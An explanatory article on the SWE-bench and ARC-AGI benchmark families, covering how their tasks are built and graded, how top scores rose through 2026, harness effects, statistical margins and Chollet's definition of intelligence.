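# SWE-bench and ARC as measures of autonomous problem solving

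## What SWE-bench and ARC are, and how their scores have moved

SWE-bench and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) are two families of tests for artificial intelligence systems. SWE-bench measures whether a system can fix faults in real software, and ARC measures whether it can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few solved examples or by trial and error. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, now extends the corpus and runs official tests under the name ARC-AGI. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench in October 2023. AI companies and their critics have both treated the results as evidence about autonomous problem solving, meaning whether a system can solve a problem from start to finish without human guidance. Early scores were very low, and commentators took them as evidence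 of language models' limits. By November 2026, the best systems scored at or near the maximum on most versions.

### A bug report and a grid puzzle

A SWE-bench task starts from a bug report that the developers of an open-source program have already resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a short example from Django, a toolkit for building websites in the programming language Python. Django's username check should have accepted only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, but it also accepted a name with a line break at the end. The pattern behind the check ended in `$`, which in Python matches the end of a text but also matches just before a final line break. The developers replaced it with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, in the two places where the pattern occurred.

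An AI system that attempts this task receives the text of the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to produce a code change. It does not see the tests used to judge that change. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others already pass and must still pass afterward, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. The system gets credit for a task only if every test passes. Its SWE-bench score, also called the resolved rate, is the share of tasks for which it gets credit.

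Puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the first two versions of the corpus, use no words. The solver sees a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. Suppose each left grid has green outlines on a black background, and the right grid is the same except that the space inside every closed outline is yellow. Outlines with a gap stay empty. The solver then gets a new left grid with other shapes and has to draw the right one. The solver isn't told the rule, and the next puzzle has a different one.

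ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static grids with small turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of handmade games with no instructions or stated goal. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols, where the player has to move around to learn what the guards do and what counts as winning.

### What a score is a score of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed scoring method, that people use to compare systems. When maintainers remove faulty tasks or change the testing software, old and new scores are no longer strictly comparable. Both the SWE-bench and ARC families have gone through several such changes.

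An agent is a model that acts in steps, using tools and seeing the results. On the Django task, an agent might search the code for the faulty pattern, edit the file, and run a short script to see whether a bad username still gets through. A model can answer a grid puzzle in a single reply, but ARC-AGI-3 has to be played step by step, which requires an agent.

The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold in some sources. It determines which tools the model can reach and what it remembers between requests (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). The harness can change a score a lot. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one of ARC Prize's two harnesses and 99.9% in the other. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each score to a "system", meaning a model together with its harness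 and its effort setting (roughly, how much computation the model may spend on thinking). This seems like good practice, though many published scores are listed with little more than the model's name.

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation set the ARC-AGI-3 baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among the players who finished it. A system's score depends on both whether it finishes and how few actions it needs, so a score of 30% does not mean that it won 30% of the games. The human score of 100% means that people can solve every game, not that the average participant did, because the median excludes everyone who failed to finish the level.

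SWE-bench has no such panel of tested people. Instead, it has a reference patch, the change that the human developers made. The patch shows that a solution exists, but not how often a competent programmer working from the same bug report would have passed the hidden tests.

Finally, a benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so near the top that it no longer separates the best systems. ARC-AGI-1 is an example. In ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's running list of scores, ten entries from June to November 2026 have exactly 98.5% on it. The same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so they are not equally good at all tasks of this kind. ARC-AGI-1 still separates weaker systems from the best ones. Meta's Muse Spark Open, on the list since October 2026, has 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1, 57.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3.

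### The scores since 2023

When SWE-bench appeared, the best model in its creators' tests was Anthropic's Claude 2, which solved 1.96% of the tasks. Ten months later, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified and reported 33.2% for its model GPT-4o. Part of this seventeenfold rise comes from fairer tasks, but the two figures alone are not enough to determine how much. OpenAI had found that some hidden tests rejected correct repairs and that some bug reports were too vague to act on. It had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500.

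The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting the score because, it said, many of the remaining tasks were faulty and models had seen some of the answers in training. Reports from spring 2026 give a higher score of 93.9%, which is best treated as unconfirmed.

SWE-Bench Pro came next, with 731 tasks whose solutions often span several files. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues, from the companies Scale AI and Reflection AI, released a repaired edition with 642 tasks. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, solved all but four of them (99.4%). Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, and the two systems' statistical margins overlap almost entirely. Dan and colleagues say that small differences at this level are not differences in capability. The set still separates weaker systems from these two,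 with Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, at 87.2%. They also picked out 51 hard tasks, on which the same systems scored from 52.9% to 98.0%. However, they chose those tasks partly because models had failed on them, so a wider spread was almost certain.

Companies have meanwhile moved to other coding tests. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's September 2026 launch announcement, lists six coding results, none from SWE-bench, with scores between 53.3% and 74.1%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 69.9% on a different test, FrontierSWE v2.

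The ARC scores have a different history, partly because ARC Prize runs the official tests itself on a semi-private set of tasks, which it does not publish but does show to commercial models during testing. In December 2024 it tested o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, on 100 such tasks from ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each task and 87.5% with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computation. By June 2026 the best score was 98.5%, and it has not changed since.

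ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, together with a public competition that tightly limited computing power and tested entrants' programs on a fully private set of tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams took part and that the winner scored 24% at $0.20 per task. Commercial models were run with larger budgets. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, and that a system the company Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%. Less than a year later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%.

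Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose fastest, after a slow start. At the launch on 25 March 2026, the foundation put frontier AI at 0.26% (it also gave a figure of 0.37%). In early May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% around the start of June, but with a reworded standing instruction to the model. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation did not retest the six earlier models, because doing so would have cost about $40,000. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) then reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra's two results came in September.

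Later models on the list score close to 100%: Google's Gemini 4 Argon has 97.46% and Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 has 97.72%, and GPT-6.2 has 100%. The list does not show which harness produced these scores. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches Astra's result in the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model keep its own earlier reasoning, rather than the 62.7% from the Standard harness used for every company's model. The later scores probably come from the Provider Adapter too. If so, the rise from July's 30.16% can't be attributed to the models alone.

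| Benchmark | Date | Best score | System | Who ran or reported it | Task set and harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Oct 2023 | 1.96% | Claude 2 | The benchmark's creators | Original tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 33.2% | GPT-4o | OpenAI | New set: 500 screened tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | Feb 2026 | 80.9% | Best in the field | Reported by OpenAI | Same 500 tasks; harnesses vary |
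| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Oct 2026 | 99.4% | Claude Opus 5 | Dan and colleagues | New set: 642 tasks; Claude Code |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Dec 2024 | 87.5% | o3, high-compute run | ARC Prize | 100 semi-private tasks; 75.7% in the low-compute run |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Jun 2026 | 98.5% | Claude Fable 5 | ARC Prize | Unmatched to Nov 2026 except by ties |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec 2025 | 54% | Poetiq, on Gemini 3 Pro | ARC Prize | Poetiq's own harness |
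| ARC-AGI-2 | Nov 2026 | 95.8% | GPT-6.2 | ARC Prize | No added system named |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | 0.26% | Best frontier model | ARC Prize | Launch version |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Jun 2026 | 1.5% | Claude Opus 4.8 | ARC Prize | Reworded instruction |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Jul 2026 | 30.16% | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize | Before the Provider Adapter results |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Sep 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize | Standard harness |
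| ARC-AGI-3 | Sep 2026 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize | Provider Adapter harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Nov 2026 | 100% | GPT-6.2 | ARC Prize | Harness not named |

Open-source entries compete separately in the ARC Prize 2026 competition, which offers over $2 million for work on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize has awarded a first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3. The third-placed entry for that prize shows pictures of the game to Gemma-4-31B, which the entrant ran locally. These entries are much smaller than the commercial systems in the table and have much lower budgets.

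The common claim that frontier models score poorly on these tests is no longer true of the best systems, though it was true of SWE-bench in 2023 and of ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026. Scores took about three years to climb on SWE-bench, across three different task sets, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. The low starting scores are partly a selection effect, because designers don't launch benchmarks that current models already pass. ARC Prize says it designs each version to go beyond the one before.

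### Useful work and unfamiliar rules

SWE-bench samples useful work, since each task is a bug that somebody wanted fixed. A system that already knows Django has an advantage on Django tasks, as a programmer would, and this is fair because knowing the tools is part of the job. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified to track autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities, because the tasks are close to real programming work.

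ARC's designers, by contrast, tried to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. The puzzles and games rely only on what the foundation calls core knowledge priors, basic notions that practically everyone has, such as that a shape is still the same shape after it moves. The tasks themselves, such as filling a green outline with yellow, have no practical use. The idea is that when learned expertise doesn't help, success depends on the ability to cope with something new. ARC Prize also claims that its games make the same demands as real-world tasks, including planning and adapting under ambiguity, but a score on the games cannot establish this.

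The two families are therefore useful together, because a high SWE-bench score may partly reflect familiarity with the code, and a high ARC score doesn't show whether the system could get through a day's work. A system can also do well on one and poorly on the other. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 but scored only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap is due to the harness, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold gain from changing two settings, but tripling 7.78% would still give only about 23%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a clearer example because ARC-AGI-2 needs no game-playing harness. It scored 97.5% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, about the same as GPT-6 Astra's 96.9%, but 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where Astra scored 95.0%.

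## How a SWE-bench task is made and graded

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) assembled the original SWE-bench tasks from finished work on GitHub, a website where developers keep and discuss open-source code. An issue is a post that reports a fault or asks for a feature. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. A merged pull request that fixes an issue gives a benchmark designer both a problem and a known solution. If its author also wrote tests for the fix, the designer can use them to check other solutions.

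### From pull requests to tasks

Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories (a repository is a project's code and its change history). They kept the 11,407 merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. For each of these, they rebuilt the program as it stood before the change, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the rest of the pull request and ran the tests again. They dropped a candidate if the program would not install or if no test went from failing to passing. They also tried to drop any candidate whose tests used a function or class introduced by the pull request, since a solver who has read only the issue can't know what to name it. OpenAI later found that at least one such task had been included. The final benchmark contains 2,294 tasks.

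Because of these filters, the tasks are not a random sample of programming work. Each has a written issue, a solution the maintainers accepted, and tests that came with it. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that keeping only merged changes with tests heavily favours small, isolated bugs. A long argument about how to redesign part of a program would rarely pass the filters.

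The researchers then split each remaining pull request in two. The changes to test files became the hidden tests, and everything else became the reference patch. The issue text that an agent receives includes comments posted before the first code change in the pull request, but no later ones, which might give away the solution.

### The pass rule

SWE-bench grades a repair with two groups of tests: fail-to-pass tests, which the repair should turn from failing to passing, and pass-to-pass tests, which must keep passing. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and a test that crashes or doesn't run counts as a failure.

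The median task in the original set has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the pull request changed, so a repair could break a part of the program that those files don't cover and still pass.

The strictness of this rule explains little of the low scores in 2023. In one experiment, Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that each reference patch had changed, and sorted its 1,078 testable patches by outcome. Of these, 110 passed every test, 26 passed all the fail-to-pass tests but broke at least one pass-to-pass test, and 35 passed only some of the fail-to-pass tests. The other 907 passed no fail-to-pass tests. Even if all 61 partly successful patches had counted, Claude 2's score in this experiment would have risen only from 4.8% to about 7.5%.

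### A plotting bug, from report to grade

One task comes from Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Its `subplots` function draws several charts side by side, and the `sharey` option makes them share a vertical axis. A user who expected 1 and 0 to work in place of `True` and `False` reported that `sharey=1` caused an error. The report included the full error message, which named the file and line where the program had stopped, and a two-line program that reproduced the error.

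The cause was a type check. If the value was exactly `True` or `False`, the code translated it into one of the four words the next step accepted ("all" for `True`, "none" for `False`). The number 1 failed this check, so it reached the next step untranslated and caused the error.

Claude 2 repaired the check by adding 1 and 0 to the values it accepted. Matplotlib's developers had instead written a patch that translates any value that isn't text and removes an old warning about whole numbers. The two repairs are not equivalent. With `sharey=2`, for example, the developers' version treats the 2 as true, while Claude 2's version still raises an error.

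To grade the repair, the testing software takes a clean copy of the old code, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. This task has one fail-to-pass test, `test_shared`, and 39 pass-to-pass tests from the same file. Claude 2's patch passed all 40, so the task counted as resolved. One of the 39, `test_exceptions`, appears from its name to check that invalid values still cause an error. If so, a solver could not have passed by deleting the code's check for invalid values. Jimenez and colleagues thought the developers' patch was more concise and readable, but that doesn't affect the grade.

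Claude 2 had some help, because this case also comes from the experiment in which the researchers gave it the right file. An agent working with the full codebase has to find the file itself, though here the error message would have led it there.

### What the screening for SWE-bench Verified changed

SWE-bench Verified has the same format and pass rule as SWE-bench, but it keeps only the tasks that passed a screening for vague issues and unfair tests, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes. Some of the original tests could also fail for reasons unrelated to the repair, such as the operating system or Python version. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers reviewed the tasks. Their screening removed 71% of the 1,699 tasks.

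This made the grades fairer but the sample less like ordinary work. Brand and Denain call the result a somewhat biased subset of real programming, in which the issue is clear and the solution unambiguous. Many real bug reports are vague, and finding out what the user meant is part of fixing them. A system that scores 80% on Verified has shown it can fix clearly described bugs, but it could score much lower on vaguely described ones.

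Not everyone runs the same 500 tasks, either. Epoch AI uses the 484 that it could validate on its own computers.

### What SWE-Bench Pro added

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, set out to build a harder and more varied benchmark. They collected 1,865 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript from 41 repositories. They published 731 of these, from 11 repositories, and kept 858 private to check whether developers have tuned their systems to the public ones. The other 276 come from code the researchers bought from start-up companies. They left out very small changes and took at most 100 tasks from any one repository. They also selected repositories by licence and used private code to try to keep the tasks out of training data.

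A Pro task also comes with much more text. One task is from Open Library, a project to make a web page for every published book. Its import tool looks up missing book details on Amazon and in a database called ISBNdb, and the agent must add Google Books as a fallback. The agent gets a problem statement, rewritten in the style of a GitHub issue, and a list of requirements. The list says, for instance, that the new function must be named `stage_from_google_books` and that new identifiers must be added to a record's existing ones instead of replacing them. If the hidden tests call new functions or classes, the agent also gets an interface listing their names and inputs.

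GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the requirements and interface but only 8.4% with the problem statement alone, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to hidden tests that reject valid solutions if they differ from the expected one. This must be part of the explanation, since a test that calls a function by name will fail if the solver chose another name. However, a requirement such as the one about identifiers also answers a question that an engineer would otherwise have to work out. The experiment removed both kinds of help at once, so it can't show how much of the drop came from each.

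OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are faulty, even with the extra text.

### How big the tasks are

| | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,294 | 500 | 731 |
| Languages | Python | Python | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript |
| Largest repository | Django, 37% of tasks | Django, nearly half | At most 100 tasks (14%) |
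| Lines changed in the reference patch | Mean 32.8, median about 15 | Mean 5 to 50 for nearly all tasks, depending on estimated time | Mean 107.4 |
| Files changed (mean) | 1.7 | – | 4.1 |
| Human time | – | 91% under an hour (reviewers' estimates) | "Hours to days" (designers' description) |

The reviewers of SWE-bench Verified estimated how long each repair would take an experienced engineer who already knew the codebase. Brand and Denain report that the reviewers put 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes, 52% at 15 minutes to an hour, 8% at one to four hours, and only three tasks at more than four hours. The reference patches change an average of 5 lines in the first group, 14 in the second and 50 in the third. According to Deng and colleagues, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines.

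These estimates may be too low. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had engineers fix four tasks from the under-15-minute group, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and it is unclear how well the engineers knew the code. But even if the typical task took twice as long as the reviewers thought, most could still be finished in a morning.

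"Long-horizon" usually describes work that takes many dependent steps over a long time. It does not fit the original SWE-bench or SWE-bench Verified; the typical reference patch in the original set edits a single function. Deng and colleagues apply the term to SWE-Bench Pro and say that its tasks may take a professional "hours to days", but this is a description rather than a measurement. Work to repair the benchmark allows a rough check. Dan and colleagues report that their engineers spent 404 hours on the repair, which apparently included solving at least 55 tasks from the revised instructions alone. Even if all of that time had gone into the solutions, they would have taken about seven hours each on average, and much of it went into reviewing. "Hours" therefore seems more plausible than "days" for a typical task.

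Some newer benchmarks have much longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks, and agents used an average of 27.2 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 used between 1.3 and 3.7 million tokens per solved task. The gap is at least sevenfold, though the comparison is loose because the models were different. Frontier agents solved fewer than 30% of the *SWE-Marathon* tasks in June 2026. SWE-Bench Pro tasks are long compared with those in SWE-bench Verified, but each is still one self-contained change with a written specification.

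### How much a small lead means

A benchmark score is an estimate, and a different set of similar tasks would give a somewhat different score. Suppose a system passes 80% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and that these tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 0.018. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 percentage points, in each direction, so the system's pass rate on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%.

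When two systems both score around 80%, the uncertainty in the difference between them is larger than in either score alone, about 5 points either way if their results are independent. By this standard, the rise in the best Verified score from 74.9% to 80.9% was just large enough to distinguish from chance, but a lead of one or two points would not be.

The two systems' results are not independent, because both attempt the same tasks. A better way to compare them is to count the tasks that only one solved. Dan and colleagues did this for GLM-5.3, which they ran in several harnesses on the 642 tasks of V2. In a comparison of two harnesses, it solved 21 tasks only with the first and 15 only with the second. The net lead of six tasks is 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to +2.8, so there may be no real difference. On the 51 hard tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.2% and Kimi K3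 88.2%, a difference of one task.

These intervals are, if anything, too narrow for claims about software in general. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, and 500 similar tasks provide less information than 500 unrelated ones. The calculation also treats every grade as correct, so it leaves out errors from faulty tests.

### What a pass requires, and what it leaves out

To pass, an agent has to understand a stranger's report, find the right place in a codebase that averages 438,000 lines in the original set, work out why the code misbehaves, and change it without breaking anything the tests cover. In runs of three models on V2, Dan and colleagues found that the odds of solving a task were about twice as high when the agent ran tests after its last edit. This may be partly because runs that are already going well are more likely to reach a final test. The tasks require real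 engineering skills, and Brand and Denain argue that near-perfect scores on Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized Python issues on their own.

SWE-bench measures autonomy only from a written issue to a finished patch. In a real project, someone must first decide which of the many open issues are worth fixing and whether a requested change is a good idea. For SWE-bench tasks, the maintainers made those decisions years ago, when they merged the reference patch.

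An agent also has nobody to ask. An engineer who is unsure what a user wants can write back, and OpenAI notes that issues and pull requests often grow out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. Verified leaves out unclear reports and Pro adds written requirements, so neither tests whether a system would notice that a request is unclear and ask a sensible question about it.

SWE-bench also leaves out code review. On GitHub, a maintainer can reject a working change because it is hard to read or duplicates existing code, and the contributor revises it, sometimes more than once. A SWE-bench agent submits one patch and gets no response to it. Deng and colleagues list code review and resolving conflicts between different people's changes as possible additions to future benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro includes many new features, but it tests only part of the work of designing them, because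 the agent often receives the names of the new functions and a list of how they should behave.

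## How ARC tasks are made and scored

ARC's designers write its tasks by hand to fit a particular idea of what intelligence is, whereas SWE-bench takes its tasks from work that programmers had already done. François Chollet set out this idea in the 2019 paper introducing the first puzzles, and it explains many of the design choices in all three versions of ARC.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

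In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as chess. A person who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and learning it takes general ability. This inference fails for a machine, because its developers can build chess knowledge into it or train it on as many games as they like. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

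His definition has three terms besides skill. Priors are what the system already knows about a task before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution has to go beyond what worked in training. Schematically, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

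Chollet made the terms precise with algorithmic complexity. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when it gets t as an input. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Then:

- Priors: P = (H(S) − H(S | the system at the start)) / H(S), which is the share of the solution already present in the untrained system.
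- Experience: E is the amount by which each new piece of data shortens what is still missing from the solution, added up over the training and divided by H(S).
- Generalisation difficulty: GD = H(S | the system at the start, the training solution) / H(S), where the training solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples.

Chollet gives an example of why GD can be above zero. Suppose a system has to label points on a line and learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", this rule fails, although it labeled both training points correctly. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

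The full formula is

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

where θ is the required level of skill, ω is the value placed on reaching it, and the sum runs over every course of training C that gets the system to that level, each weighted by its probability p(C). As a made-up example, suppose two systems always reach the same skill on a task with GD = 0.4 and E = 0.3. If the first starts with P = 0.1, its ratio is 0.4/0.4 = 1. If the second starts with P = 0.5, its ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so it gets half the credit for the same performance.

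An ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 score is the share of tasks solved, not a value calculated from this formula. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given output, and Chollet considered it impractical to measure a system's prior knowledge in full. ARC is designed to hold the other terms steady: every solver gets the same few examples, the puzzles are meant to need only basic knowledge, and the test tasks are meant to be new to both the system and its developers. Among ARC's weaknesses, Chollet listed that it has no measure of generalisation difficulty and that nobody had established whether scores predict performance on anything else.

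If a company trains a model on a very large number of similar puzzles, the model's prior knowledge and ARC score both rise, but by Chollet's definition it may be no more intelligent than before. ARC scores alone therefore don't show whether one system is more intelligent than another or has just had more training on such puzzles.

Chollet's definition of intelligence is also open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet claimed only that his definition could guide research, not that it was the one true definition. That weaker claim is enough to justify the puzzles, but not treating an ARC score as a measure of intelligence as a whole.

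### What the solver has to know already

Every test assumes some knowledge. Chollet tried to limit ARC to core knowledge, which psychologists think is innate, and to list all of it:

- Objects: cells that touch or share a colour can form one object, an object continues to exist when something covers part of it, and objects can affect each other by contact.
- Goals: it can help to see the left and right grids as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as finding an efficient path.
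- Numbers: counting, comparing and sorting, with simple addition and subtraction, and no quantities above about 10.
- Geometry and topology: lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying, and the difference between inside and outside.

The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) adds simple physics, such as gravity and bouncing, to the list, along with the idea that some objects act with intent. It also rules out letters, written numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

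Chollet acknowledged that scientists have not settled what humans know innately, and that ARC may not capture it well. Adults who solve the puzzles also have decades of experience with diagrams and games, which ARC's list of priors leaves out.

### A small puzzle, from examples to answer

In one task in Chollet's paper, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a smaller, made-up puzzle with the same rule, where R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and dots are black cells.

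An ARC task gives the solver example pairs of input and output grids, from which it must infer the rule that turns each input into its output. In the example below, the cell marked R moves three cells to the right and stops next to the cell marked B, which stays in place.

```
Example 1
. . . . . .          . . . . . .
R . . . B .    ->    . . . R B .
. . . . . .          . . . . . .
```

Example 2
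. B . .              . B . .
. . . .        ->    . R . .
. . . .              . . . .
. R . .              . . . .

Test
. . . . . . .
. B . . . . R    ->    ?
. . . . . . .
```

The first example fits several rules. Red might move three cells right, move to the fourth column, or move until it meets blue. In the second example, red moves up two cells and stays in the second column, so only the last of these rules fits both examples. In the test grid, red must therefore move left, which it did in neither example, and stop in the third column. The correct answer has `. B R . . . .` as its middle row and black cells everywhere else.

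*PotARCin* (2026), a study of what high ARC-AGI-1 scores show, connects this to Chollet's definition by treating the examples as the experience and the rule inferred from them as the skill. The system acquires and uses the skill within a single task.

The original tasks have 3.3 examples on average, and their grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with up to 10 colours. The solver also has to work out the size of the answer grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Giving credit for each cell would reward solvers that do nothing. In the puzzle above, copying the test grid unchanged would get 19 of the 21 cells right.

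Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid, and after each attempt the solver learned only whether it was right. The limit is now two. ARC Prize (2025) explains that some tasks are deliberately ambiguous, and a second guess also protects solvers from ambiguity the designers missed. The small puzzle would be ambiguous if red and blue were diagonal, since neither example shows which way red should move first. The limit applies to submitted answers. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 under this rule, so the six attempts behind that score must have been drafts, from which it could submit at most two answers.

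### Who gets to see which tasks

Each version of ARC has some public tasks and some hidden ones.

| | Public, for training or demonstration | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 tasks | 400 tasks | 100 tasks | 100 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games | – | 55 games | 55 games |

According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the training tasks show the format and let a system learn the core knowledge, while the public evaluation tasks let researchers measure their own progress. The private set is for competition entries, which run on the organiser's computers without internet access. Commercial models can't be tested this way because they run on their companies' servers, so ARC Prize added the semi-private set for them in 2024 and accepts that some of its tasks could leak. ARC Prize counts a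 score as verified only if it ran the test itself on hidden tasks, because companies that test their own models may use different tasks and prompts.

Hidden tasks can also leak through scores. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that four competitions returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Entrants could use each score to check whether a change had helped, and over many rounds could tune their programs to those tasks without seeing them.

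Another problem with ARC-AGI-1 was that its public evaluation tasks seemed easier than the private ones. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues matched the evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. A system that scores much higher on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks than on its hidden ones may therefore have learned the public tasks.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3's public games aren't comparable with the official scores, because the designers deliberately made the hidden games harder and gave them mostly different mechanics. Outside researchers generally have access only to the public games. *Schema* (2026), for instance, describes a system tested on all 25 of them.

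### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

The first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, exposed a weakness in the benchmark. The best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%. Most of the successful programs used brute-force search, trying huge numbers of combinations of simple grid operations, such as "rotate" or "recolour", until one reproduced all the examples. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half of the private tasks might reward computing power rather than efficient reasoning.

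For ARC-AGI-2 they removed from the evaluation sets every task that an entry had solved in the 2020 contest. They also wrote new tasks that combine ideas in ways that make such a search much longer:

- Several rules at once. In one task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each one into a hole of the same shape.
- Steps that depend on earlier steps. The solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on where the previous one ended up.
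- Rules that depend on context. The solver stacks shapes at the side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of their outline determines which side.
- Symbols defined inside the task. A set of small rectangles with holes serves as a key. A shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle that has the same number of holes.

Combining rules makes tasks harder to solve by brute force. For example, a search program with 100 basic operations can form 10,000 sequences of two operations but 10 billion sequences of five. A person doesn't search this way and can often see from the examples that a cue matters.

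The winning program from 2020 scored 17% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on those of ARC-AGI-2. This drop is weaker evidence that ARC-AGI-2 resists brute force than it appears, because the designers had removed the tasks that brute-force programs could solve. One version of o3 also fell from 53% to 3%, so the new tasks were harder for different methods too. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise.

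### How people did on ARC-AGI-2

Evidence about human performance on ARC-AGI-1 was limited at first. Two people tried the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. *ARC Prize 2024* describes a separate study in which researchers assigned ten online workers to each public evaluation task. For 99% of the tasks, at least one of the ten workers found the solution. This shows that the puzzles are solvable, but not how an ordinary person would score.

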